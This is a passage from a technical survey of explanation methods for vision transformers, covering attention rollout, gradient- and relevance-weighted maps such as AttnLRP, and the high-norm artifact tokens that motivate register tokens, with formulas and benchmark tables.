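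Rollout remains in use, often as an improvement on last-layer maps. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses it because it follows attention through the residual connections of all layers, and makes the calculation differentiable so that the model can be trained to produce maps that resemble human attention. Such training can make a map more plausible, but whether it also makes the map more faithful depends on how well rollout describes the model.

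### Common variants

Many implementations let the user replace the average over heads with the maximum or the minimum. The minimum keeps only what all heads share. Many can also discard the lowest weights in each layer before multiplying. Gildenblat's *vit-explain* package offers both options. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) used this package and discarded 80 percent of the weights. For one picture in the paper, the map was hard to interpret with plain averaging and became crisper when only the top 10 percent of weights remained.

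Discarding weights produces contrast by design. If we remove every weight of 0.2 from the worked example and rescale the rows to sum to 1, p1 ends up with 0.38 and p2 with 0.23. The ratio between them rises from 1.2 to 1.6, even though the model is the same and the calculation uses less information about it.

Defaults differ between tools. PyHealth, a library for medical models, offers only the average over heads. The toolkit documented in OpenXAI's *attn rollout* takes the minimum and discards 90 percent of the attention weights. A visualiser on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, takes the average and also discards 90 percent. Its code rescales incorrectly, dividing each column, instead of each row, by the row totals. This does no harm while every row sums to 1, but after weights are discarded, rows can sum to less. If a token loses all its attention weights, its row total is 0.5,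 so the code doubles the weight that other tokens place on it. Two rollout maps of the same image and model are therefore comparable only if the settings and the code match.

Some researchers leave out layers. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, needed to decide which parts of an image a small device should send to a server for classification. They plotted [CLS] attention in all 12 layers of DeiT-Tiny, a small supervised model. In their example, attention was noisy in the early layers, focused on the animal in the middle layers and shifted towards the background in the last ones. Full rollout accumulates the early noise, so they multiplied only the attention maps from layers 7 to 12, a range they chose by testing which patches were most useful to the server. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise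 uses only the last layers of an image encoder, and *SkipPLUS* (2024) skips the first few layers in a different attribution method.

Leaving out early layers brings back part of the original problem. A rollout that starts at layer 7 treats each token entering that layer as if it still represented its own patch, although six layers have already mixed the tokens. The shortened rollout may still work better in practice if noise from the early layers would cause more error than ignoring their mixing does.

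### Testing the assumptions

**The equal split.** Rollout assumes that attention and the residual path contribute half each, in every layer and for every token. Nobody measures this for the model at hand. DINOv2, for example, scales the output of each attention layer by learned factors, as Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, points out, so its true split is not one half. The choice matters even in the worked example:

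| Residual share, layer 1 | Residual share, layer 2 | [CLS] | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The middle row shows the result without the identity matrix. In the last row, the residual path carries 80 percent of layer 1, and p2 is ahead again. The reversal that rollout seemed to reveal therefore depends on the residual path's share, which the method fixes in advance. A later section covers measurements of how much the residual path actually carries.

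**Value vectors and MLPs.** *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes rollout as a simplified model that keeps only attention and residual connections. In this model, a token passes on its whole content in proportion to the attention weight. In a real model, each head passes on a value vector with far fewer dimensions than the token, which necessarily loses information. In the worked example, rollout assigns p1 0.09 for the path through p2. If the value matrix in layer 2 removes exactly the part of p2's token that came from p1, this path carries nothing from p1, but rollout still assigns it 0.09. MLPs don't move information between tokens, but they can strengthen or erase what a token has collected.

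Averaging the heads gives each one the same influence. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that flat heads dilute the strong ones. Their version multiplies the maps for head 1 across all layers, then does the same for head 2, and so on. It keeps only the values well above the mean in each result, then combines the results. This avoids the dilution but assumes that heads with the same number correspond across layers, which is questionable because the numbering is arbitrary and every layer mixes its heads' outputs before passing them on. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) instead weights each head by how strongly it attends to visual tokens. That may suit a model that handles both text and video, but a head can attend strongly to visual tokens and still contribute little to the answer.

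Attention weights are never negative, so their products and sums aren't either. A rollout map therefore can't show that a patch counts against a class. For example, if a wolf-like dog stands on a doormat, the doormat may lower the score for "wolf". Rollout can give the doormat a high or low weight, but neither shows whether the doormat raised or lowered the score.

Attention rollout gives the same map for every class because, like a last-layer attention map, the rollout map is complete before the classifier runs. PyHealth's rollout function accepts a target class for compatibility with its other methods, but ignores it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) uses a model that classifies breast scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", where a doctor would want to know what supports one class over the others. Rollout can't show this, and in the paper's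 example of a malignant case, its map was also more dispersed than those from most of the alternative methods. The usual remedy is to weight the attention matrices by gradients for the chosen class before multiplying them.

The last two assumptions limit rollout as an explanation of a prediction, but they do not matter for tracing where the content of [CLS] came from. The equal split and the missing value vectors cast doubt on rollout even for that more modest use.

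### How repeated multiplication blurs the map

Every multiplication averages rows of the previous result, so the rows of $R$ tend to grow more alike with depth. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, analysed this with the Dobrushin coefficient. To compute it, take the two rows that differ most, add up the absolute differences between their entries and halve the sum:

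$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 1 if two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens, and 0 if all rows are identical. It is 0.5 for $\hat{A}^{(1)}$ in the worked example.

When the coefficient is close to 0, the [CLS] row is nearly the same as the row of any patch. All rows approach one common row, which Biccari and colleagues show is the average of each column, meaning the average weight each token receives from all tokens. The map then no longer contains anything specific to [CLS], and a map drawn from a patch of sky would look the same. The map can still be uneven, because some tokens may receive much more weight than others.

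Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The rollout's coefficient, averaged over the test data, fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy barely changed. Much of the fall in the coefficient follows from the fixed split. If attention were perfectly even, adding half the identity matrix would halve the differences between rows in every layer, and the coefficient would be 0.125 after three layers and about 0.000001 after 20, which is not far from the measured values.

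In vision models, attention is less even and the effect is slower. Rola computed rollouts for the small, base and large versions of DINOv2 and averaged them over 512 images, which gave coefficients of 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022. Averaging over images also makes rows more alike, so these figures overstate the blur in a single map. For single images, Rola's calculations show only that the coefficient averages at most 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065. So the rows must be nearly identical in the large model, which has 24 layers, but may not be in the other two.

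Taken literally, the result for the large model would mean that its patch tokens were all nearly the same. But these tokens work well for segmentation and depth estimation, which require different information at different patches. Rola concludes that whatever keeps the tokens distinct must be among the things rollout leaves out or fixes in advance: the value vectors, the MLPs, the normalisation and the true strength of the residual path.

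### How one token can take over

A token that receives attention from every other token can dominate a rollout map even if the later layers assign it no attention. Suppose that in each of the first six layers, every token gives 30 percent of its attention to the same patch in a corner of the sky. That patch then has a weight of about 0.30 in every row of the rollout matrix. The later layers only average these rows, so its weight stays near 0.30. If the other 196 tokens share the remaining 0.70 about equally, the corner patch is more than 80 times as bright as any of them, and the rest of the map looks black.

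*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in rollouts of six language models. The rollouts concentrated weight on a few unimportant tokens, and those of different sentences were hard to tell apart. In three of the models, words can attend only to earlier words, which by itself pushes weight towards the start of the sentence, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. The other three models have no such restriction, so the restriction can't be the whole cause.

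Discarding low weights doesn't solve the problem, because the weights on the dominant token are among the highest and are kept. Taking the minimum over heads helps only if at least one head in each layer gives that token a low weight.

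## Maps weighted by class gradients and relevance

Suppose a photograph shows a cat beside a dog, and a classifier gives both labels a high score. The attention map and the rollout are the same for both labels, so a map of the patches that support "cat" must also use the cat score. Most methods do this with a gradient, which measures how quickly the score would rise if a single attention weight increased slightly.

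This gradient depends on the value vectors, which a plain attention map leaves out. A head's output for token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, so the gradient of the score $y_t$ for class $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial o_i}$$

Changing the head's output in the direction of $g_i$ raises the score fastest. The gradient is positive if $v_j$ points roughly the same way as $g_i$ and negative if it points the opposite way.

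Suppose the [CLS] token gives a weight of 0.3 to each of two patches, one on a cat and one on a dog. If the gradients of the cat score are 2 for the cat patch and −1 for the dog patch, multiplying the weights by the gradients gives 0.6 and −0.3. For the dog score, the gradients might be −1 and 2, which would swap the two results.

### The method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) multiplied this gradient by relevance, which they computed using rules based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the class score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays constant. In ordinary layers, Chefer and colleagues count only positive contributions. If a neuron has relevance 0.8 and its inputs contribute 3, 1 and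 −2, they receive relevance of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

Dividing relevance in proportion to each input can produce enormous values at a residual connection. If the connection adds 100 and −99 to get 1, this gives the two paths 100 and −99 from a relevance of 1, which is still the right total. In attention, the weights multiply the value vectors, and the usual rule would give the full relevance to each factor, doubling the total. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the results in both cases so that each side gets a share between zero and the whole. In the residual example, each path gets about 0.50.

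The full method has six steps:

1. Choose a class, and set its relevance at the output to 1 and that of all other classes to 0.
2. Pass the relevance back through the layers, so that every attention weight in every head gets a relevance.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight.
4. Multiply each relevance by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
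5. Add the identity matrix in each layer and multiply the layers together, as in rollout.
6. Take the [CLS] row, drop its first entry and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

As a formula, with layer 1 nearest the input:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\Big[\big(\nabla A^{(l)} \odot R^{(l)}\big)^+\Big], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)} \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $\nabla A^{(l)}$ holds the gradients and $R^{(l)}$ holds the relevances. The previous section used $R$ for the rollout matrix, which is different. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and $\mathrm{mean}_h$ averages over heads.

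Rollout fixes the residual path's share at one half, whereas in this formula the share depends on the size of the gradients and relevances. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the averaged products in a two-layer model, then $C = I + E_1 + E_2 + E_2E_1$. When the entries of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are small, the last term is negligible and the map is close to a sum of the layers' maps. It then does little to correct for the mixing of tokens, the problem rollout was meant to address.

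### Results on ImageNet

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked 10 to 90 percent of the pixels and measured the model's average accuracy. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when the least relevant are masked first. They also used mean IoU to compare the maps with human-made object masks for 4,276 ImageNet images. The baselines included Grad-CAM, an older class-specific method for convolutional networks, which they adapted to the last attention layer.

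| Map | Accuracy, most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Mean IoU with object masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Chefer and colleagues, full method | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |
| Last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 18.2 | 52.9 | 59.9 |

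The full method did best on all three measures. It beat rollout by 3.0 and 1.1 points in the removal tests, which measure faithfulness, and by a larger margin, 6.5 points, in the overlap with object masks, which measures plausibility.

The last two rows give results without parts of the method. Using only the last layer worsened each measure by about one to two points, so most of the advantage over last-layer attention comes from weighting the attention within a layer rather than from combining layers. Replacing the gradients with attention weights had a similarly modest effect.

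The evidence that the maps separate classes consists mainly of example pictures. In photographs with two objects, the method highlighted a different object for each label, while rollout and LRP gave nearly the same map for both. Grad-CAM's maps also changed with the label, but Chefer and colleagues found them unconvincing. In the removal tests, deleting the most relevant pixels first lowered accuracy to 17.0 with maps for the predicted class and 16.0 with maps for the correct class. The difference is small partly because the two classes are the same whenever the model is right.

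Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended the approach to models that handle images and text together. They also simplified it by replacing the relevances with the attention weights, so the central term becomes $(\nabla A \odot A)^+$. This version, often called GAE or GenAtt, is gradient-weighted rollout. By the equation at the start of this section, each entry of $\nabla A \odot A$ equals $g_i \cdot (A_{ij} v_j)$, which estimates how much the vector that token $i$ receives from token $j$ raises the class score.

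### AttnLRP: different rules for attention

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) uses relevance again, but without gradient weighting or rollout. It passes relevance all the way back to the pixels and keeps negative values, so a map can show evidence against a class. This requires rules for two operations that standard LRP handles badly.

**Softmax.** Chefer and colleagues pass relevance through the softmax unchanged. An input of exactly zero can then receive relevance, and a later step that divides by this input produces enormous numbers. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this rule in the language model LLaMa 2, relevances reached about $10^{15}$, compared with at most 4 under their own rule:

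$$R_i^{\mathrm{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ is the resulting attention weight, and $R_i$ is the relevance of that weight. An input of zero now gets zero relevance. The relevances of the inputs no longer need to sum to the original total, because a constant term absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that a softmax whose $N$ inputs are all zero still outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs.

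**Matrix products.** Attention adds up products of the form $A_{ji}V_{ip}$, where $V_{ip}$ is one number in a value vector. AttnLRP first divides the relevance of the sum $O_{jp}$ among these products according to their size. It then gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The split is equal because the product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither deserves more credit. Splitting equally also keeps the total constant without rescaling. The half that goes to the attention weight continues through the softmax to the queries and keys, so the method also accounts for why the weight was high.

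In vision transformers these rules alone gave noisy maps, so Achtibat and colleagues added the γ-rule in the linear layers. It favours contributions with the same sign as a neuron's output, which dampens those that cancel out. They then removed pixels from 3,200 ImageNet images and measured ViT-Base's class score. The table shows the average gap in this score between removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. A larger gap is better.

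| Method | Gap in class score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Rollout | 1.31 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

CP-LRP is an earlier method that treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the value vectors. With the γ-rule, it scores within 0.13 of AttnLRP. So almost all the improvement on images comes from reducing noise rather than from AttnLRP's new rules for attention. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax in vision models when speed matters. The new rules made more difference in language models. They raised the score for LLaMa 2's next-word predictions on Wikipedia articles from 7.85 to 10.93.

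The γ-rule has a strength setting that needs tuning for each model and dataset. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) also report in *DAVE* that pixel-level maps often contain regular patterns that come from patch embedding and attention rather than from the image.

### Later variants

Most recent variants keep gradients and attention but change how they combine heads or layers. *GMAR* (2025) keeps rollout but weights heads by the total size of their gradients, measured by absolute values or squares, instead of averaging them equally. This ignores the sign, so a head that strongly lowers the class score can count as much as one that raises it. In tests on a ViT-Large model fine-tuned on small images from 200 classes, *GMAR* beat rollout on all four measures. The gain was tiny when pixels were added in order of importance (12.16 against 11.97) and larger when they were removed (10.64 against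 12.17, where lower is better). Grad-CAM did better than both on removal, at 10.09.

When a method multiplies layers together, the product of many small numbers can shrink to almost nothing. One rollout-based method produced nearly blank maps for ViT-Base and scored worse than a random order. To address this, *SkipPLUS* runs an attribution method several times, starting from a different layer each time, and adds up the maps. It begins at the middle layer because the early layers add noise. It works with almost any attribution method, including ones that don't use attention maps.

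*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) also adds the layers' attention maps instead of multiplying them, and weights heads by the size of their gradients. It chooses the first layer to include by comparing candidates on validation images and keeping the one with the best score on a faithfulness test, such as removing pixels. Among six methods tested on five datasets, its maps correlated most strongly with changes in the model's output, but the correlations were still low, between 0.03 and 0.16, where 1 is perfect. Choosing the layer by one faithfulness test may also give the method an advantage in a related one.

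Ali and colleagues' formula is ambiguous about which gradient to use. It takes the gradient of the loss, but elsewhere they describe sensitivity to the class score. With an ordinary classification loss, these have opposite signs, because increasing a helpful attention weight raises the score but lowers the loss. If an implementation uses the loss gradient, keeping only positive products would remove the evidence for the class and keep the evidence against it.

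A drawback of adding up layer maps is that the sum does not correct for the mixing of tokens before each layer.

### What gradients add, and where they fail

Ayyar and colleagues' method filters each head's rollout separately. It has versions with and without gradients, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of what gradients contribute. In their tests on photographs of Mexican buildings, adding gradients lowered the removal score from 0.323 to 0.282 (lower is better) but raised the insertion score only from 0.867 to 0.878.

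Gradients describe the effects of small changes, but removing a patch is a large change. If an image shows two dogs and either is enough for the label, both can get low values, because slightly reducing the attention to one may barely affect the score. The problem is worse if the gradient is computed from the final probability, because a probability near 1 can hardly rise further. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use the class score before the final softmax.

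The gradient with respect to an attention weight also measures the effect of changing that weight alone, but a token's weights must sum to 1. Suppose the gradients for two patches are 2 and 3. Both are positive, so both patches appear to support the class, but shifting attention from the second to the first would lower the score.

In deep networks, gradients can also change erratically when the input changes slightly. In Achtibat and colleagues' test on ViT-Base, multiplying the pixels by their gradients scored only 0.80. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored −0.04, no better than a random order.

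Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025), in *LibraGrad*, trace part of the problem to specific transformer components. Layer normalisation cancels the overall size of its input, so doubling a token's numbers leaves the output almost unchanged. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results therefore gives a total close to zero, even though the layer's whole output came from that token. Products cause the opposite error, because each factor is credited with the whole result. They correct both errors only in the backward calculation, so the model's predictions stay the same. They treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants, and halve the gradients where two branches multiply.

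They tested the correction by removing the most important patches first and measuring how much accuracy fell, with larger falls scoring higher. For ViT-Base on ImageNet, the correction raised GenAtt's score from 58.2 to 61.6 and FullGrad+'s from 44.2 to 63.1. FullGrad+ doesn't use an attention map. It multiplies the tokens in every layer by their gradients and adds the results, along with the contributions of the model's constant terms. The correction also improved gradient methods on MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. AttnLRP scored 38.5 in the ViT-Base test, below GenAtt, but ranked above it in Achtibat and colleagues' results, so the ranking depends on the test.

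### Whether the result is still an attention map

The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) treats Chefer and colleagues' method as relevance propagation that goes beyond displaying attention. That seems right, because the attention weights are identical for the cat and the dog, so the difference between the two maps comes entirely from the gradients and relevances. The attention weights don't appear as a separate factor in the original formula.

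GenAtt, *GMAR* and FocusViT stay closer to attention because they multiply by the attention weights directly. A patch that receives no attention in a layer gets zero in that layer's map, whatever its gradient. But [CLS] may not have attended strongly to a bright patch, since a large gradient can make up for a small weight. A patch with a large weight can also be dark because its value vector lowers the class score. Such a map is better read as an estimate of how much the information from each patch raises the score of one class, and its caption should name that class.

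This also means the method needs a score to explain. DINO is trained without class labels, so it needs an added classifier before the method can show which patches support a class. The dog-breed and indoor-scene classifiers described earlier share one plain attention map, but the gradient-weighted map can highlight the dog for one and the carpet for the other.

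## High-norm patch tokens and the artifacts they cause

Rollout and the gradient-weighted methods start from the model's attention weights. In many vision transformers, the largest weights fall on a few patches of plain background, such as sky or a blank wall. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced these artifacts to a small number of patch tokens with unusually high norms.

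"Vision Transformers Need Registers" starts with DINOv2, because the object-discovery method LOST worked much worse with it than with the original DINO. DINOv2's last-layer [CLS] maps had isolated bright spots, as did those of DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Of the four model families compared, only DINO produced clean maps. Choosing a different head doesn't avoid the spots in the large DINOv2 model, because they appeared in every last-layer head, though more strongly in some.

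### How the tokens stand out

In DINOv2-g, the 40-layer giant version, most patch tokens leave the last layer with a norm below 100, while a small separate group has much higher norms. Darcet and colleagues set the boundary at 150 by hand and found 2.37 percent of tokens above it. In a 224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches, that would be about 6 of 256 tokens. In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) used 500 ImageNet photographs and measured average norms of 434.0 for such tokens and 57.6 for the rest. The boundary of 150 suits only this model, because typical norms differ between models.

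The high-norm tokens separate from the others around layer 15. They appear only after about a third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, from tiny to giant, only the three largest had them. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to the MLP of layer 6 and to fewer than ten neurons.

To find where high-norm tokens occur, Darcet and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each patch and its four neighbours immediately after the patch embedding, before any layer had mixed the tokens. Patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours, so the model could discard their contents without losing much information about the image. *SinkPruner* (2026) describes the same pattern in CLIP, where spikes in [CLS] attention coincide with high-norm tokens in uniform background regions.

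High-norm tokens are also more common near the edges of the image, and at some grid positions more than 20 percent of tokens had norms above the boundary. Darcet and colleagues point out that people usually put the main object in the centre of a photograph, which leaves background at the edges. But image content doesn't fully explain where the tokens appear. In the official DINOv2 model, the frequent positions formed vertical stripes because the training code shrank the grid of position embeddings from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 without smoothing it first. The stripes disappeared when Darcet and colleagues added the smoothing.

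### What the tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to examine what information the tokens contain. A linear probe takes a token from a trained model and predicts some property from a weighted sum of the token's numbers. Training the probe adjusts only its own weights, not the model's. A successful probe shows that the token contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the token might encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

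Two probes tested how much local information the tokens hold. The first predicted the patch's position in the grid, which the model adds to each token at the start. It was correct for 41.7 percent of normal tokens and 22.8 percent of high-norm tokens, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.79 patches for normal tokens and 5.09 for high-norm tokens. The second reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens.

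To test for global information, they picked one patch token at random from each image, either normal or high-norm, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. The table shows the accuracy in percent on six of their 14 datasets, with the [CLS] token for comparison.

| Dataset | Normal token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
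| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Cars (car models) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| CUB (bird species) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| PASCAL VOC | 70.8 | 89.7 | 89.1 |

High-norm tokens did better than normal ones on all 14 datasets. The Aircraft result is the most striking, because a patch of sky or tarmac contains almost no information about an aeroplane's model, yet its high-norm token was enough to identify the model in about four of five images. Different random choices of token changed the Aircraft score for either type by only about half a point. On ImageNet, the advantage of high-norm tokens was just 3.2 points.

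### The storage hypothesis

From these findings, Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens "to *store*, *process* and *retrieve* global information". They saw no harm in the behaviour itself, but it overwrites information about individual patches, which tasks such as segmentation need. Giving the models spare tokens for global information should let the patch tokens keep their local information. These spare tokens, called register tokens, are the subject of the next section.

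The hypothesis fits the location of the tokens and their late appearance in training. It also fits the results for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. MAE's attention maps had no artifacts, and Darcet and colleagues suggest this is because its training loss applies only to patches and never requires a summary of the whole image. But they could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the artifacts. Model size matters within the DINOv2 family, but DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had artifacts even at base size.

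### How far the pattern extends

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis came from DINOv2-g. In 2026, Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the experiments on that model and extended them to others. They confirmed that in DINOv2-g, DeiT3-M (the medium DeiT-III) and OpenCLIP-B, high-norm tokens occur in uniform image regions. In DINOv2-g, high-norm patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal patches to lie in areas with little information.

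Bright spots in the attention map do not always coincide with high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues used "artifact" and "high-norm token" interchangeably, which works for DINOv2-g but not for DINOv2-L, where a patch can dominate the attention map without having a particularly high output norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found some tokens in DINOv2-L's last layer with unusually long key vectors but unusually short query and value vectors. Only a few of these tokens also had a high output norm. This helps explain the mismatch, because attention depends on the key, and a long key gives a large dot product with any query that points in a similar direction, whatever the token's output norm.

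Outside the DINOv2 family, model size poorly predicted which models had high-norm tokens. DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B both had them, despite having fewer than 300 million parameters, and the norms in OpenCLIP-B were higher than in the much larger OpenCLIP-H. DINOv2's small and base versions had none, which agrees with the original finding.

For the probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues needed a cutoff that would work for every model, so they counted the 2 percent of each model's tokens with the highest norms as outliers. Every model therefore has outliers, even DINOv2-S, which serves as a comparison case because its feature-norm map has no artifacts. Accuracies in the table are in percent, and a lower pixel error is better.

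| Model | Position accuracy, normal / outlier | Pixel error, normal / outlier | ImageNet accuracy, normal / outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.48 / 7.60 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76 / 8.19 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.53 / 7.05 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05 / 19.18 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.44 / 13.38 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
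| PVT-b2 | 37.84 / 100.00 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

For DINOv2-g, the reproduction supports the hypothesis more strongly than the original experiment did. Compared with the original, the advantage of high-norm tokens on ImageNet was 18 points instead of 3, and their position accuracy was much lower.

The position results for the smaller models are mixed. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that outliers did worse than normal tokens in these models too, but in OpenCLIP-B the probe located 8.19 percent of outliers correctly and only 6.76 percent of normal tokens. Its average distance from the true position was nevertheless larger for outliers, at 6.38 patches compared with 3.87 for normal tokens. Always guessing the centre of the image would give 5.35. This could happen if outliers favour a few positions, because the probe could guess one of those positions every time and be exactly right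 for some outliers but far off for the rest. The two measures also disagree in DeiT3-M, where outliers had slightly lower accuracy but a smaller average distance than normal tokens. Position accuracy was so low for all tokens in both models that it is weak evidence of what high-norm tokens have lost.

The pixel errors are more consistent, since outliers did worse in all four standard vision transformers. Outliers also did worse on position in DINOv2-S, so some loss of local detail seems to accompany high-norm tokens even in a model without artifacts. The models differ more clearly in classification, where outliers had an advantage of only 1.4 points in DINOv2-S, compared with about 10 points in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B.

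Swin and PVT, the last two models in the table, are hierarchical transformers, which start with a fine grid and merge it into coarser ones. Neither has a [CLS] token, so both average the final patch tokens to represent the image. Swin computes attention within small windows, and its high-norm tokens form clusters on meaningful regions instead of isolated spots. These tokens were better than normal ones for reconstructing pixels and slightly better for classification. In PVT, high-norm tokens did worse than normal ones at both tasks, and their patches did not resemble the neighbouring patches. The storage hypothesis fits Swin only in part and doesn't fit PVT at all.

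PVT's perfect position score needs some caution. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute it to PVT's convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches and so preserve the layout, and they found that accuracy rose steadily with the norm. There may be a simpler reason, because PVT's final grid has only 49 tokens, and the 2 percent with the highest norms amount to about one token per image. If that token were always in the same corner, a probe could reach 100 percent by always predicting that corner.

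### Stored information or a fixed signal?

Other researchers doubt that high-norm tokens store much about the image. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann found that the high-norm tokens of DINOv2-g all point in almost the same direction. Within an image, the angle between them averaged 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees for patch tokens in general. Between images, their average directions differed by only 5.5 degrees.

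Wang, Zhang and Salzmann predicted this direction from the model's weights alone. They approximated each layer by a matrix, as if the image consisted of a single token, and multiplied the matrices together. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by such matrices tends to turn it towards the direction they stretch most, and makes it longer. From layer 20 onwards, the predicted direction was very close to that of the real high-norm tokens. They concluded that these tokens mostly contain no local or global information about the input.

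That conclusion seems too strong, given that a classifier could identify the aircraft from just one of these tokens. The two findings are compatible because the tokens are so long. Two vectors of length 434 that differ by 5.5 degrees have endpoints about 42 apart, which is nearly three quarters of the length of a normal token. A linear probe can predict the class from the small part that varies between high-norm tokens, even though they share a much larger part.

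In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the length of such tokens comes from a few very large numbers, which they call massive activations. These numbers occupy the same places in the vector for every image, although the patches they occur in vary. When Sun and colleagues set the two largest to zero in layer 13 of the large CLIP model, where they first appear, ImageNet accuracy dropped significantly. When they instead set these values to their average over many images, accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy therefore depends on the large values being present but not on their varying with the image, so Sun and colleagues describe them as fixed biases, constants that the model adds to its calculations.

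This experiment replaced only two of the roughly one thousand numbers in a token, and the others may still describe the image. In DINOv2 models that have register tokens, Sun and colleagues replaced every number in all the registers, in every layer, with its average, and ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. If registers serve the same function as high-norm patch tokens, classification can do without whatever image information those tokens contain, though other tasks might still depend on it. The probes support the claim that models store global information in these tokens, but there is much less support for the claim that models retrieve and use it.

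Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, regard high norms as a late symptom of a broader behavior they call lazy aggregation. A label for the whole image doesn't specify which patches matter. Because attention connects all patches, information about the object can spread into the background, which usually has more patches than the object. To measure this, they found the patch token most similar to the final [CLS] state in each image and checked whether it lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 42.7 percent of images for a supervised vision transformer and 68.4 percent for a ResNet, a convolutional network that averages its patch features instead of using [CLS]. A DINO vision transformer scored only 45.3 percent, despite having no high-norm tokens. Adding registers to the supervised model removed its high norms but didn't improve its score, which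 was 41.5 percent.

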